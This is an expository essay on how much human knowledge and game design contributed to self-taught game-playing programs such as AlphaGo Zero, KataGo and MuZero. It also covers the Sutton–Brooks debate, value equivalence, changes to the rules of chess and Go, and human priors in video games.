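Marcus thinks the domain-knowledge list omits the most important things DeepMind supplied. The programmers built tree search into every version of AlphaGo Zero instead of having the program learn it, and they chose the convolutional layers. They also knew Go well. The seventeen people who wrote the paper included Fan Hui, a former European champion, and ten of them had worked on the original AlphaGo. Marcus argues that this knowledge guided their choices, including the decision to use board symmetry for Go but not for chess.

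Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari-playing system, which he considers closer to a blank slate. The Atari system had no rules, no input format designed for a particular game, no extra data from symmetries and no tree search. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go, failed and didn't report it, though his only reason is that the experiment would have been easy to run. He argues that if the Atari system could not have mastered Go, some of AlphaGo Zero's strength must come from its additional structure.

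DeepMind measured the effect of search in Elo ratings, a scale on which a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's top-ranked move without search. Search during play therefore added over 2,000 points, on top of its contribution during training.

Silver and colleagues also compared network designs by training each on the same self-play games. Switching from the older AlphaGo design to a residual network, in which layers add to their input instead of replacing it, gained over 600 points. Using one network instead of two for both outputs gained about another 600. Researchers had developed residual networks for recognising images, so the gain from using them came from human engineering but not from knowledge of Go.

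DeepMind's definition does not count the search and the network design as domain knowledge, because the program can learn chess without anyone replacing them, as AlphaZero showed. The definition therefore supports the claim that AlphaGo Zero had almost no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, but not the broader phrase "tabula rasa". A search that looks ahead with perfect rules also suits a particular class of problems, those in which a program can calculate exactly what each action will do.

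*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a more general reason for treating search differently from knowledge of Go. Sutton argues that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows, and that researchers should build in these methods and let the program discover facts about its subject. On this view, designers should supply tree search. Go researchers spent years using human understanding to reduce the need for search, and Sutton considers that effort irrelevant, or worse, once programs could search effectively on a large scale.

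Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but claims that progress later levels off and that the knowledge can even get in the way of further progress. He lists symmetries among the things designers should not build in, so AlphaZero follows his advice more closely than AlphaGo Zero. Convolution is harder to fit into his argument, because he notes that modern vision systems still use it, along with "certain kinds of invariances", without explaining why these deserve an exception.

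The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. His first objection was that convolution is itself a human design. He argued that making a network learn the same thing would increase the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also have to design a suitable network and training procedure for most problems. Brooks concluded that the newer methods still need human ingenuity, but in a different place, and that a fair comparison should count the total cost, including computing and electricity.

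Some of Brooks's examples concern labelled images, which self-play does not use. But his points about network design and cost apply directly to AlphaZero, which used thousands of specialised chips. Sutton and Brooks both accept that built-in knowledge can save computing power, but they disagree about whether the saving matters in the long run.

### How much KataGo gained from knowledge of Go

David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, measured such savings with his Go program, KataGo. It uses much the same training loop as AlphaZero, starts from random play and learns from no human games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, using about 1.4 GPU-years of computation, about a fiftieth of the roughly 74 that ELF used.

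To find out where the improvement came from, Wu ran shorter training runs of about two days, each with one component missing. He then calculated how much longer training took to reach the same strength without it:

| Component removed | What it does | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| *General improvements* | | |
| Varied search effort | Searches deeply on only some moves, so that more games finish | 1.37 times as long |
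| Forced exploration with pruning | Tests unlikely moves but removes the wasted tests from the training targets | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Gives local parts of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Gives the network an extra training target | 1.30 times |
| *Go-specific improvements* | | |
| Predicting ownership and score | Teaches the network who will hold each point and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 times |
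| Go features and endgame shortcuts | Marks certain Go patterns in the input and shortens the end of games | 1.55 times |

The Go features and shortcuts therefore cut training time by about a third. Multiplying the factors gives a speed-up of about 3.6 times from the four general improvements and about 2.6 times from the two Go-specific ones, or about 9.1 times altogether. Wu thinks the total is probably an underestimate, because several improvements were still becoming more useful when the short runs stopped. The total is also accurate only if the improvements work independently, which these runs did not test.

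The split between general and Go-specific gains depends on how one classifies the prediction of ownership and score. These targets are specific to Go, but the idea of predicting the parts of a result as well as the result itself is more general. A program that learns only that it lost has to work out which part of the board caused the loss. If it also learns who ended up with each point, it can correct the part it misjudged. Counting this prediction as a general improvement changes the split to about 5.9 for general methods and 1.55 for knowledge of Go.

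One of the Go features shows how such knowledge saves training time. A "ladder" is a capturing sequence that can run across the board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training, probably in part because each convolutional layer combines information from a small area. KataGo's input marks stones that a ladder can capture, so its network does not have to learn to identify them.

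Wu's experiments support Brooks's view that human knowledge still reduces the resources needed for training, and fit Sutton's view that general methods provide most of the gain. They cannot show whether the benefit of the Go features would eventually disappear, because Wu measured how fast each version learned rather than the highest strength it could reach. The short runs reached roughly the strength of human professionals, well below KataGo's final level.

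One of Marcus's lesser criticisms was that AlphaGo Zero could play on only one size of board and might need retraining from scratch for any other. KataGo does not have this limitation. A single network learned to play on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, under varying rules, because Wu chose to vary the training games.

Even the improvements that Wu calls general may not help equally in every game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that Go and chess may need computing power divided differently, because finishing more long games of Go is a different aim from searching more chess positions.

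### Later tests without convolution or tree search

Convolution suits Go well, partly because captures depend on neighbouring points. It suits chess less well, as Silver and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced AlphaZero, because a queen can cross the whole board in one move and a pawn's options depend on its row. Marcus had written that he would be astonished if DeepMind could match its Go results in a similar training time without convolution or something that served a similar purpose.

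Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, has since provided a partial test in chess. Its developers replaced convolution with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which lets information pass directly between any two squares. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reported that how well this worked depended heavily on how the network represented the squares' positions.

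Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, measured the effect of a representation designed for chess. A standard transformer can give each square a fixed label for its location. Their version lets the network adjust the links between squares according to the pieces on the board. They did not program how the pieces move, but in one example the trained network had learned to connect a rook's square with the squares a rook's move away. In a test with small networks that played without search, the network with the chess-specific design was 83 Elo points stronger than the one with fixed labels. The chess-specific design also matched the fixed-label network's strength with about 60% of the size and computation.

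Leela was more than 100 points stronger with the full-sized transformer than with a convolutional network of similar size. Leela's developers had trained the older network separately, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. Both tests used networks trained on stored self-play games, so neither shows how the designs would compare over a complete run of self-play. Still, the results suggest that a strong chess program does not need convolution, and that a structure people have fitted to the game can help.

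Evidence from Connect Four, a smaller game, is weaker. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) compared two AlphaZero-style players, one with a plain network and one that used convolution. The plain version showed no sign of being unusually weak, but the players also differed in their training and computing power.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) provides a closer test of Marcus's guess about the Atari system. It describes QZero, a Go program trained without tree search. Like the Atari player, QZero uses Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each possible action. After five months of training on seven GPUs, it reached the rank of 5 dan on an online Go site, a strong amateur level. Liu and Wang put its Elo rating at 2,000 to 2,100, compared with about 2,200 for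 the original AlphaGo's network and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's, both without search.

QZero shows that a program can learn to play Go well without tree search, even with modest computing power. It was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it, so its rating is not the method's upper limit. But it kept a convolutional network modelled on AlphaGo Zero's, random rotations and reflections, a filter that blocks illegal moves, Tromp-Taylor scoring and the 722-move limit.

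The network also needed help to start learning. In three attempts with ordinary Q-learning, its outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. Liu and Wang then added an initial training phase in which the network learned from the final results of games, and all three attempts succeeded. The failures with ordinary Q-learning make Marcus's guess more plausible, although nobody has reported testing the original Atari system on Go.

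Liu and Wang also built a preference about playing style into QZero's reward. Earlier Go programs often stopped competing for points once the result was hard to change, and Liu and Wang wanted QZero to keep competing, as a human player would. They therefore made the reward for a win grow with the margin, from about 5.4 for half a point to about 9 for 99.5 points.

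## MuZero: learning the rules instead of being told them

QZero learned Go without a tree search, but it still relied on the rules to block illegal moves. DeepMind's MuZero kept AlphaZero's tree search but replaced the rules in it with a learned dynamics model, a network trained to predict the consequences of actions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on Atari video games. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), released when the work appeared in *Nature* a year later, announced that the program masters these games "without needing to be told the rules". That is accurate for the search, but the rules still shaped every game MuZero trained on.

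### Three networks and a hidden state

Whenever AlphaZero's search tries a move, a simulator applies the rules and returns the resulting position. MuZero uses three networks instead:

- The representation network, h, turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a large block of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics network, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
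- The prediction network, f, turns a hidden state into move probabilities and a value, much as AlphaZero's network does for a board position: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

In Go, the hidden state consists of 256 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, each the same shape as the board. The numbers only have to lead to good predictions, so they don't have to describe stones.

To train the networks, the program picks a position from a stored game, applies h once and then applies g five times, using the moves that were really played. This produces six hidden states, one for the chosen position and one for each of the next five. The loss adds up their errors:

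l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The three terms in the brackets measure errors in reward, value and policy. Here u is the reward from the environment, z is the target for the value and π is the move probabilities from the search. As in AlphaGo Zero, the last term penalises large weights. In board games, z is the final result and there is no separate reward term. In Atari games, z combines the rewards from the next ten steps with the search's estimate of later rewards.

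Each hidden state is computed from the one before, so when the fifth prediction is wrong, training also adjusts the earlier steps that produced it. This favours hidden states that are still useful several moves later.

### One move of Go

Suppose Black is considering a move that would capture three white stones. MuZero handles the decision as follows:

1. The environment supplies the current board and the seven before it. The representation network turns them into the hidden state s⁰.
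2. The environment lists the legal moves. MuZero rules out all other moves at the root, the starting point of the search.
3. The search tries the capture. The dynamics network computes s¹ from s⁰ and the point where Black would play. Nothing removes the three white stones. If the capture is good for Black, the numbers in s¹ have to lead the prediction network to a better estimate for Black.
4. The search tries White's replies from s¹ without a list of legal moves. It can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after the game should have ended.
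5. After 800 simulations, MuZero picks a move based on how often the search visited each one. The environment places the stone, removes any captured stones and returns the real new board. The next search starts from that board, so errors in imagined positions don't build up from one move to the next.
6. When the game ends, the environment counts the score and reports the winner, which gives the value target for training.

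The difference from AlphaZero is therefore confined to the look-ahead:

| Decision | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Which moves are legal now | Rules | Rules |
| Which moves are legal in an imagined position | Rules | Learned probabilities |
| What an imagined move does | Rules | Dynamics network |
| Whether an imagined game has ended | Rules | No check; learned value |
| What a real move does | Rules | Rules |
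| When the real game ends and who won | Rules | Rules |

The rules also reach the networks through the training targets. The search never considers an illegal move at the root, so π always gives such moves a probability of zero, and the network learns to do the same. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this is why the search doesn't need a list of legal moves in imagined positions. *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this method only suits searches that follow the network's probabilities, and describes a similar agent that learns to predict the legal moves directly, which allows other kinds of planning.

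DeepMind handled the end of the game in a similar way. During training, it treated the final position as lasting forever with the same result, so a search that runs past the end should keep producing that result.

The input formats also contain some knowledge of the games. Designing the formats for chess, for example, required knowing its rules. DeepMind extended the history from 8 positions to 100 so that the networks could predict draws correctly. Each move enters the dynamics network as eight grids that show where the piece starts, where it lands and what a pawn becomes if promoted.

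### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's rating at Go and matched it at chess and shogi when both programs used 800 simulations per move. Its networks were smaller, with 16 residual blocks (groups of layers) compared with AlphaZero's 20. Training for each board game used 1,000 TPUs to generate games and 16 to adjust the networks.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also gave the learned model a tougher test, using searches much longer than those in training. When they increased the thinking time in Go from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move, MuZero gained more than 1,000 Elo points. AlphaZero improved by almost the same amount. In Go at least, replacing the rules with a learned model seems to have hurt performance very little.

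The 57 Atari games are a different kind of test because the program sees only screen images and DeepMind gave no planner their rules. Scores are on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. In Breakout, for example, random play scored 1.72 points, the human 30.47 and MuZero 864, so MuZero's result was (864 − 1.72) / (30.47 − 1.72), or about 3,000%. Across all the games, MuZero compared with the best earlier programs as follows:

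| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | Not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

R2D2 and LASER learn without a model of the game. MuZero Reanalyze learns more from limited experience by searching old positions again with newer networks.

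The averages don't show that MuZero scored below the human tester in six games. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored zero points, while the human scored 4,753. In Skiing and Solaris, it did worse than random play.

Longer searches also helped less in Atari than in Go. The benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest may be because the learned model was less accurate. Search during training mattered more. When they replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning and removed the search, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The built-in search that Marcus considered an important part of AlphaGo Zero was therefore still important in MuZero, where it used a learned model instead of the rules.

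### Value equivalence: why the model is partial

Many learned models predict what the agent will see next. MuZero's model only has to predict reward, value and policy, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect them. Schrittwieser and colleagues give the analogy that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a precise form. Silver was a co-author of both this paper and the MuZero paper. Their starting point is the update that many planning methods use to estimate how good a state s is:

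(Tπ v)(s) = average of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

The average is over the actions that the policy π might choose and the states s′ that might follow. The function v assigns a value to each state, r is the reward and γ is the discount. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

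For example, suppose a robot opens a door and is equally likely to find a red room or a blue room. There is no immediate reward, γ is 0.9 and both rooms have a value of 10, so the correct update is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A model that always predicts the red room also gives 9, so it is just as good for planning even though it is wrong half the time. If the blue room's value falls to 4, the correct update becomes 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 6.3, but the model still gives 9, so it is no longer equivalent.

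Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions can only narrow the range of models that fit, and that enough of them leave only the true one. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a table of transition probabilities has 100 × 99 × 4 = 39,600 numbers that can vary freely. If the table must give the right updates for 4 independent policies and 50 independent functions, at most 20,000 can still vary freely. With 100 independent functions, only the true table fits.

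Grimm and colleagues also tested the principle on small tasks, such as moving through four connected rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. When they limited the size of the models, those trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than those trained to predict the next state. This supports the idea that a small model should mainly represent what matters for the task. The link to MuZero is looser, and they call it a conjecture that ignores many details. They suggest that MuZero performs well partly because its training covers many policies and many functions.

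Later theory has strengthened the link. According to He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) in *What model does MuZero learn?*, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed that when a simplified version of MuZero's loss is small, the model is also close to satisfying a related form of equivalence. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for MuZero-style learning, but only for linear systems with random noise, which are much simpler than Go.

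A partial model has drawbacks when rewards change or are very rare. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes a case where the reward changes in one zone of an environment, but MuZero's value targets for states outside the zone stay the same when they should change too. If a game never gives a reward during training, a model that always predicts zero fits the reward and value targets perfectly, however little it represents about the game. This may have contributed to MuZero's score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge, although finding the first reward in that game is also hard.

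### What MuZero's model contains

MuZero learns from the actions its own policies chose, so its model may be poor at predicting what would happen if MuZero behaved differently. Jinke He and colleagues tested this on pole-balancing, a simulated Moon landing and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout, and compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the total the environment actually gave.

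For the agent's own behaviour, predictions a step or so ahead were almost exact, but the error grew for predictions further ahead. When He and colleagues checked every possible sequence of eight actions in pole-balancing and of four actions in the other two tasks, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in pole-balancing and the Moon landing. This limits planning, because the search may find a better policy without identifying it as better.

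In the last experiment, He and colleagues compared planning with the learned model to planning with the true one. They ran each search with and without the policy network's probabilities, which normally steer MuZero towards moves it already favours. Without this guidance, the learned model gave some useful results in pole-balancing but failed completely in the Moon landing and Breakout. With guidance, planning with the learned model improved on the policy network in pole-balancing and the Moon landing, though much less than planning with the true model did. In Breakout it did not improve on the policy network.

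He and colleagues conclude that MuZero's policy network, as well as saving time, keeps the search among actions for which the learned model is fairly accurate. AlphaZero doesn't need this protection, because it searches with the game's actual rules, which are equally reliable for good and bad moves.

The experiment makes MuZero look weaker than it is in normal use. To isolate the model, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, which gives errors more chance to build up. They also didn't test board games. Their results are therefore compatible with MuZero's success in long Go searches, where the policy and value networks both helped.

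In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games, 9 by 9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for several imagined moves but were blurry after 20. In the Atari games they were less accurate, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout.

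They also decoded part of a Gomoku search and found impossible positions. In one, a player had put a stone on an occupied point, and in another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The second error did no harm, because the value still showed a win for Black. DeepMind's treatment of final positions was meant to keep the values accurate past the end of the game, and on average they stayed accurate for about ten moves.

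Guei and colleagues suggest that such errors often do little damage because the search averages many value estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. Playing strength kept rising with longer searches in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man it fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, probably because the errors had become too large.

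The decoder may make the model look more complete than DeepMind's original, because Guei and colleagues trained it together with the other networks. This favored hidden states that kept board details MuZero could otherwise have dropped. But there is strong evidence that MuZero's search doesn't follow the rules exactly. MuZero has learned a substitute for them that works well near the positions and moves it encounters in play.

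### Learning without an environment that enforces the rules

MuZero's planner reached superhuman strength at Go without access to the rules. But every training example came from an environment that enforced them, so the result doesn't show that a program can learn Go without the rules. Recent successors have mostly changed how the planning works. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand many parts of the search tree at once, and *OptionZero* (2025) learns to plan with sequences of several actions, though both still need an environment to train in.

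*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) introduced MuZero Unplugged, which can learn entirely from a fixed record of past attempts, without interacting with the environment during training. It beat earlier methods on a standard set of tests covering Atari games and continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces rather than button presses.

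However, if people produced the record, the system is learning from human data again. If another program produced it, that program needed an environment of its own, and the rules enter through its experience. The learner also can't test actions that are missing from the record, which makes the weakness that He and colleagues found more serious.

*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) investigated conditions in which MuZero Unplugged might struggle, including records that cover too few situations and environments that involve chance. It proposed a simpler method that looks only one step ahead with the learned model. On the Atari tests this method scored 43% higher, and it took one hour to reach a level that took MuZero Unplugged 17.8 hours. A deep search may be a disadvantage when there is no new experience to correct the model.

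*VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) provides the most direct recent test of value prediction from fixed records. Its system uses recorded attempts at movement and object-handling tasks to learn to reach any chosen goal. It treats a later state in an attempt as the goal and learns a value based on the number of steps needed to get there. The model doesn't have to predict what the next state looks like.

On 17 datasets that describe each state in numbers, VPFlow succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 32.9% for the strongest comparable method without a model. On 13 datasets of images, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%. Training VPFlow to predict the next hidden state made those predictions far more accurate but lowered the success rate, which is good evidence for the main idea behind value equivalence. But VPFlow searches only among actions similar to those in the record, so whoever or whatever made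 the record still limits what it can do.

The other alternative is the physical world, whose laws nobody has to program. DeepMind hoped that MuZero's methods would help in robotics and industry, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents MuZero as a way to plan where the rules are unknown. But people would have to decide what counts as success in the physical world and build sensors to measure it, whereas an Atari game already displays a score.

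Practice would also take much longer. At the games' normal speed of 60 frames per second, the 20 billion frames that MuZero used for each Atari game amount to more than ten years of play. Even the 200 million frames used by the version designed to learn from less data would take about 39 days. A computer can run many games at once and faster than normal, but a robot has to practise in real time, so developers would need many robots or a method that learns from far less experience. If the robots worked around people, they would also record human behaviour, so the training would no longer be free of human data.

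## Board games and video games as products of human culture

DeepMind trained MuZero in environments that enforced rules other people had invented. Players developed Go, chess and shogi over many centuries, and companies designed the Atari games to sell to the public. People tend to abandon games they find confusing, one-sided or dull, so players had already spent a long time selecting the games that reached AI researchers. If the qualities that please people also make a game easier for a machine to learn, a self-taught program benefits from the preferences of generations of players, even though it isn't trained on their games.

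### How players changed chess and Go

Chess probably began in India in the 6th century and reached Europe through Persia and the Muslim world, according to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020). In medieval Europe, the queen moved only one square diagonally, and the bishop jumped exactly two. Players gave both pieces their modern long-range moves in the 15th century. In the Persian game, a player could win by capturing everything except the enemy king. Stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, counted as a win, not a draw as it does today. Castling took its current form only in the 17th century, according to *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022), the journal version of the same study.

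Tomašev and colleagues, interpreting these changes to chess centuries later, relate them to entertainment because the modern rules keep the result uncertain for longer. In Go, by contrast, people counted game results before they changed the rules.

In Go, White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. Most professional tournaments have used komi since about 1950. Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2002* (2002), a news page of the Japanese Go association, describes how komi rose. One tournament raised it from 4.5 points to 5.5 in 1955, and others followed. A survey of about 15,000 games played between 1996 and 2001 found that Black still won 51.86% of them. Chance would typically shift that figure by only about 0.4 percentage points in a sample that large, so Black's advantage was almost certainly real. The association's directors voted to raise komi to 6.5 points. China had moved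 directly to 7.5 that spring because its scoring method has no equivalent of 6.5.

In 2005 a survey of 1,042 games with a komi of 6.5 points found that Black won 50.51%, according to a post in Sensei's Library's *Current statistics?* (2006). The sample is too small to show that the change worked, since chance could easily move the result by 1.5 percentage points, but the association was clearly trying to make the game fair. The half point prevents ties. AlphaGo Zero also trained with komi, so the winners of its practice games depended partly on a number that people had adjusted to make their own games fair.

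Komi changed what counted as good play as well as the balance of results. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Black's older strategies, which aimed for a safe win by about three points, were no longer enough, so Black had to play more ambitiously.

Researchers have begun to study such changes across many games at once. The Digital Ludeme Project, led by the game designer Cameron Browne, describes games as combinations of "ludemes", units such as *step*, *slide* and *hop*. Browne and others, including the board-game historian Alex de Voogt, set out the foundations in a 2019 report. *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,182 games in the project's software, Ludii. Describing every game in the same vocabulary lets researchers measure how similar two games are. Mancala games, in which players move counters around rows of pits, form a group clearly separate from the rest. A collection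 like this can help trace how rules spread and recombine, but it mostly contains games that somebody thought worth recording, so it can't show how many others players tried and dropped.

### Scoring Go without an agreement between players

Human Go players usually stop before they have settled everything on the board. A group of stones is "dead" if its owner could not save it from capture. At the end of the game, the players agree on which groups are dead and remove them without playing out the captures.

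Under Japanese and Korean rules, players have good reason to agree on which groups are dead, because playing on to prove it can lose them points. These rules count captured stones plus territory, meaning the empty points a player surrounds, so a player who places extra stones inside their own territory to capture a dead group fills in points that would have counted. Chinese rules count a player's own stones as well as the empty points they surround, so playing on doesn't lower their score, but players still normally agree to save time. Nihon Ki-in's *The Japanese Rules* (1989) asks players to apply the rules with "good sense and mutual trust".

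A program that starts with random moves may stop playing while the borders between territories are still open, which is why Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring. The rules in Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* treat every stone still on the board as alive. The game ends after two consecutive passes. Each player scores one point for every stone of their own colour and one for every empty point from which paths of adjacent empty points lead only to that colour.

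Suppose Black surrounds an area of ten connected points that contains one dead white stone. Two human players would agree that the stone is dead and remove it, and Black would get ten points. If the game ends with the stone still there, Tromp-Taylor scoring gives White one point for it and gives nobody the nine empty points, because they connect to stones of both colours. Black has to capture the stone before the game ends to get all ten. AlphaGo Zero therefore had to learn to finish such captures, or at least to recognise when they mattered.

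Programs can handle the Japanese approach only if someone specifies the steps. For example, KataGo's rules add two "cleanup" phases after normal play under territory scoring.

Tromp-Taylor scoring was designed for people as well as machines. Bill Taylor, one of its creators, wanted rules that beginners could follow, and said that promising newcomers had given up Go because removing dead stones for free looked unfair. His account is some evidence that people select rules for being easy to learn, but he was campaigning for simpler rules, and the Japanese approach has still survived.

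### AlphaZero on altered chess

Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind worked with Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, to find out what happens when one rule of chess changes. They trained AlphaZero from scratch, with the same settings, on ordinary chess and on each of nine variants. Each of the ten resulting programs then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. White's score below is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of draws.

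| Version | Change | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute | Plausible openings (ordinary chess = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | None | 51.8% | 50.8% | 1 |
| No castling | Castling banned | 53.3% | 51.3% | 0.4 |
| Late castling | Castling banned for ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% | 0.5 |
| Pawn one square | No double first step | 51.6% | 50.3% | 32,000 |
| Stalemate wins | Stalemate is a win | 53.0% | 51.1% | 1.5 |
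| Torpedo | Pawns can always move two squares | 56.8% | 54.0% | 0.5 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the third row | 53.6% | 50.9% | 21 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can retreat one square | 51.1% | 50.1% | 41 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can step sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 266 |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 0.5 |

The last column uses entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probabilities over different moves. For the first 20 moves of ordinary chess, counting both sides' moves, the entropy is 28.58, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 2.6 trillion (e²⁸·⁵⁸) openings.

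Ordinary chess is not the best version on any of these measures. At one second per move, it was more even than six of the variants and less even than three. Two of those three, Pawn one square and Pawn-back, also produced the most draws. Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No castling and Stalemate wins produced fewer draws than ordinary chess but gave White a bigger advantage. Players who want a game that is fair, decisive and varied seem to face a trade-off, and modern chess is one of several reasonable compromises.

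Two of the variants, banning castling and counting stalemate as a win, partly undo historical changes to the rules. Both increased White's advantage in the fast games, which fits the idea that later rules made chess fairer. At one minute per move, however, the differences from ordinary chess were only 0.5 and 0.3 points, which could be chance in samples of 1,000 games.

Changing the way pawns move also changed the value of the other pieces. A knight was worth about three pawns in ordinary chess but only 1.8 in Pawn-sideways. Kramnik found some of the patterns in this variant "alien". AlphaZero needed no new settings to play it, although a human expert would have to relearn a good deal.

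This is evidence that AlphaZero doesn't depend on the exact rules that history produced, but it is much weaker evidence about rules in general. All nine variants keep the board, the pieces and almost all the other rules that players selected. Tomašev and colleagues also had no independent way to measure how strong each program was. They assumed the programs were about equally strong because the rule changes were small, and they compared the resulting games, not how quickly each program learned.

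The study also gave human players new chess variants. No-castling chess had its first tournament in Chennai in January 2020, and 89% of the games had a winner.

### Removing familiar meanings from a video game

Video games borrow from everyday life as well as from other games. A player who sees a key and a door knows what to do with them. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on such knowledge. They built a game in which a character has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and spikes, pick up a key and reach a door. They then made versions that looked different but worked the same way. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

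Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program on a smaller version of the game because the full version was too hard for it. The program earned extra reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict.

| Version | Average time for people | Average deaths | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 | – |
| Objects are plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 | No significant change |
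| Objects have misleading pictures | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 | Not tested |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 | No significant change |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 | No significant change |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 | Nearly twice as many actions |
| All these clues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 | Not tested |

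In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. The version with every clue hidden was so frustrating that many people gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25.

The pictures of keys and ladders made no measurable difference to the program, which had never learned what they meant. It did perform better when objects that looked alike behaved alike, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to the inductive bias of its convolutional network. Designers usually draw every ladder in a game the same way to help human players, and this consistency also suits convolutional networks, which are a common type.

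The comparison has limits. The program's results are averages over five successful training runs, which exclude any failures. The program also needed about 4 million actions to finish a simple game that people finished in about 3,000, so any help it got from consistent graphics was small compared with the help people got from their prior knowledge.

Human expectations can also make players do worse. In another game, players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found bonuses hidden in the empty space.

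### Playing out of curiosity

If designers arrange a game to keep people interested, a program that only looks for new experiences might make progress without being told what counts as success. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Their program never received the game's score as a reward. It rewarded itself for being surprised:

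reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

xₜ is the current screen and aₜ is the action. The function φ turns a screen into a shorter list of numbers, and the network f predicts that list for the next screen. The reward is the squared error of the prediction. As the program spends more time in one part of a game, its predictions improve and the reward there shrinks, so it has to go somewhere new to earn more.

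Burda and colleagues also hid the signal that a game had ended, because in some games this signal reveals the goal. In Breakout, for instance, a program that gets a reward of one for every moment it stays alive can score well without any information about the score.

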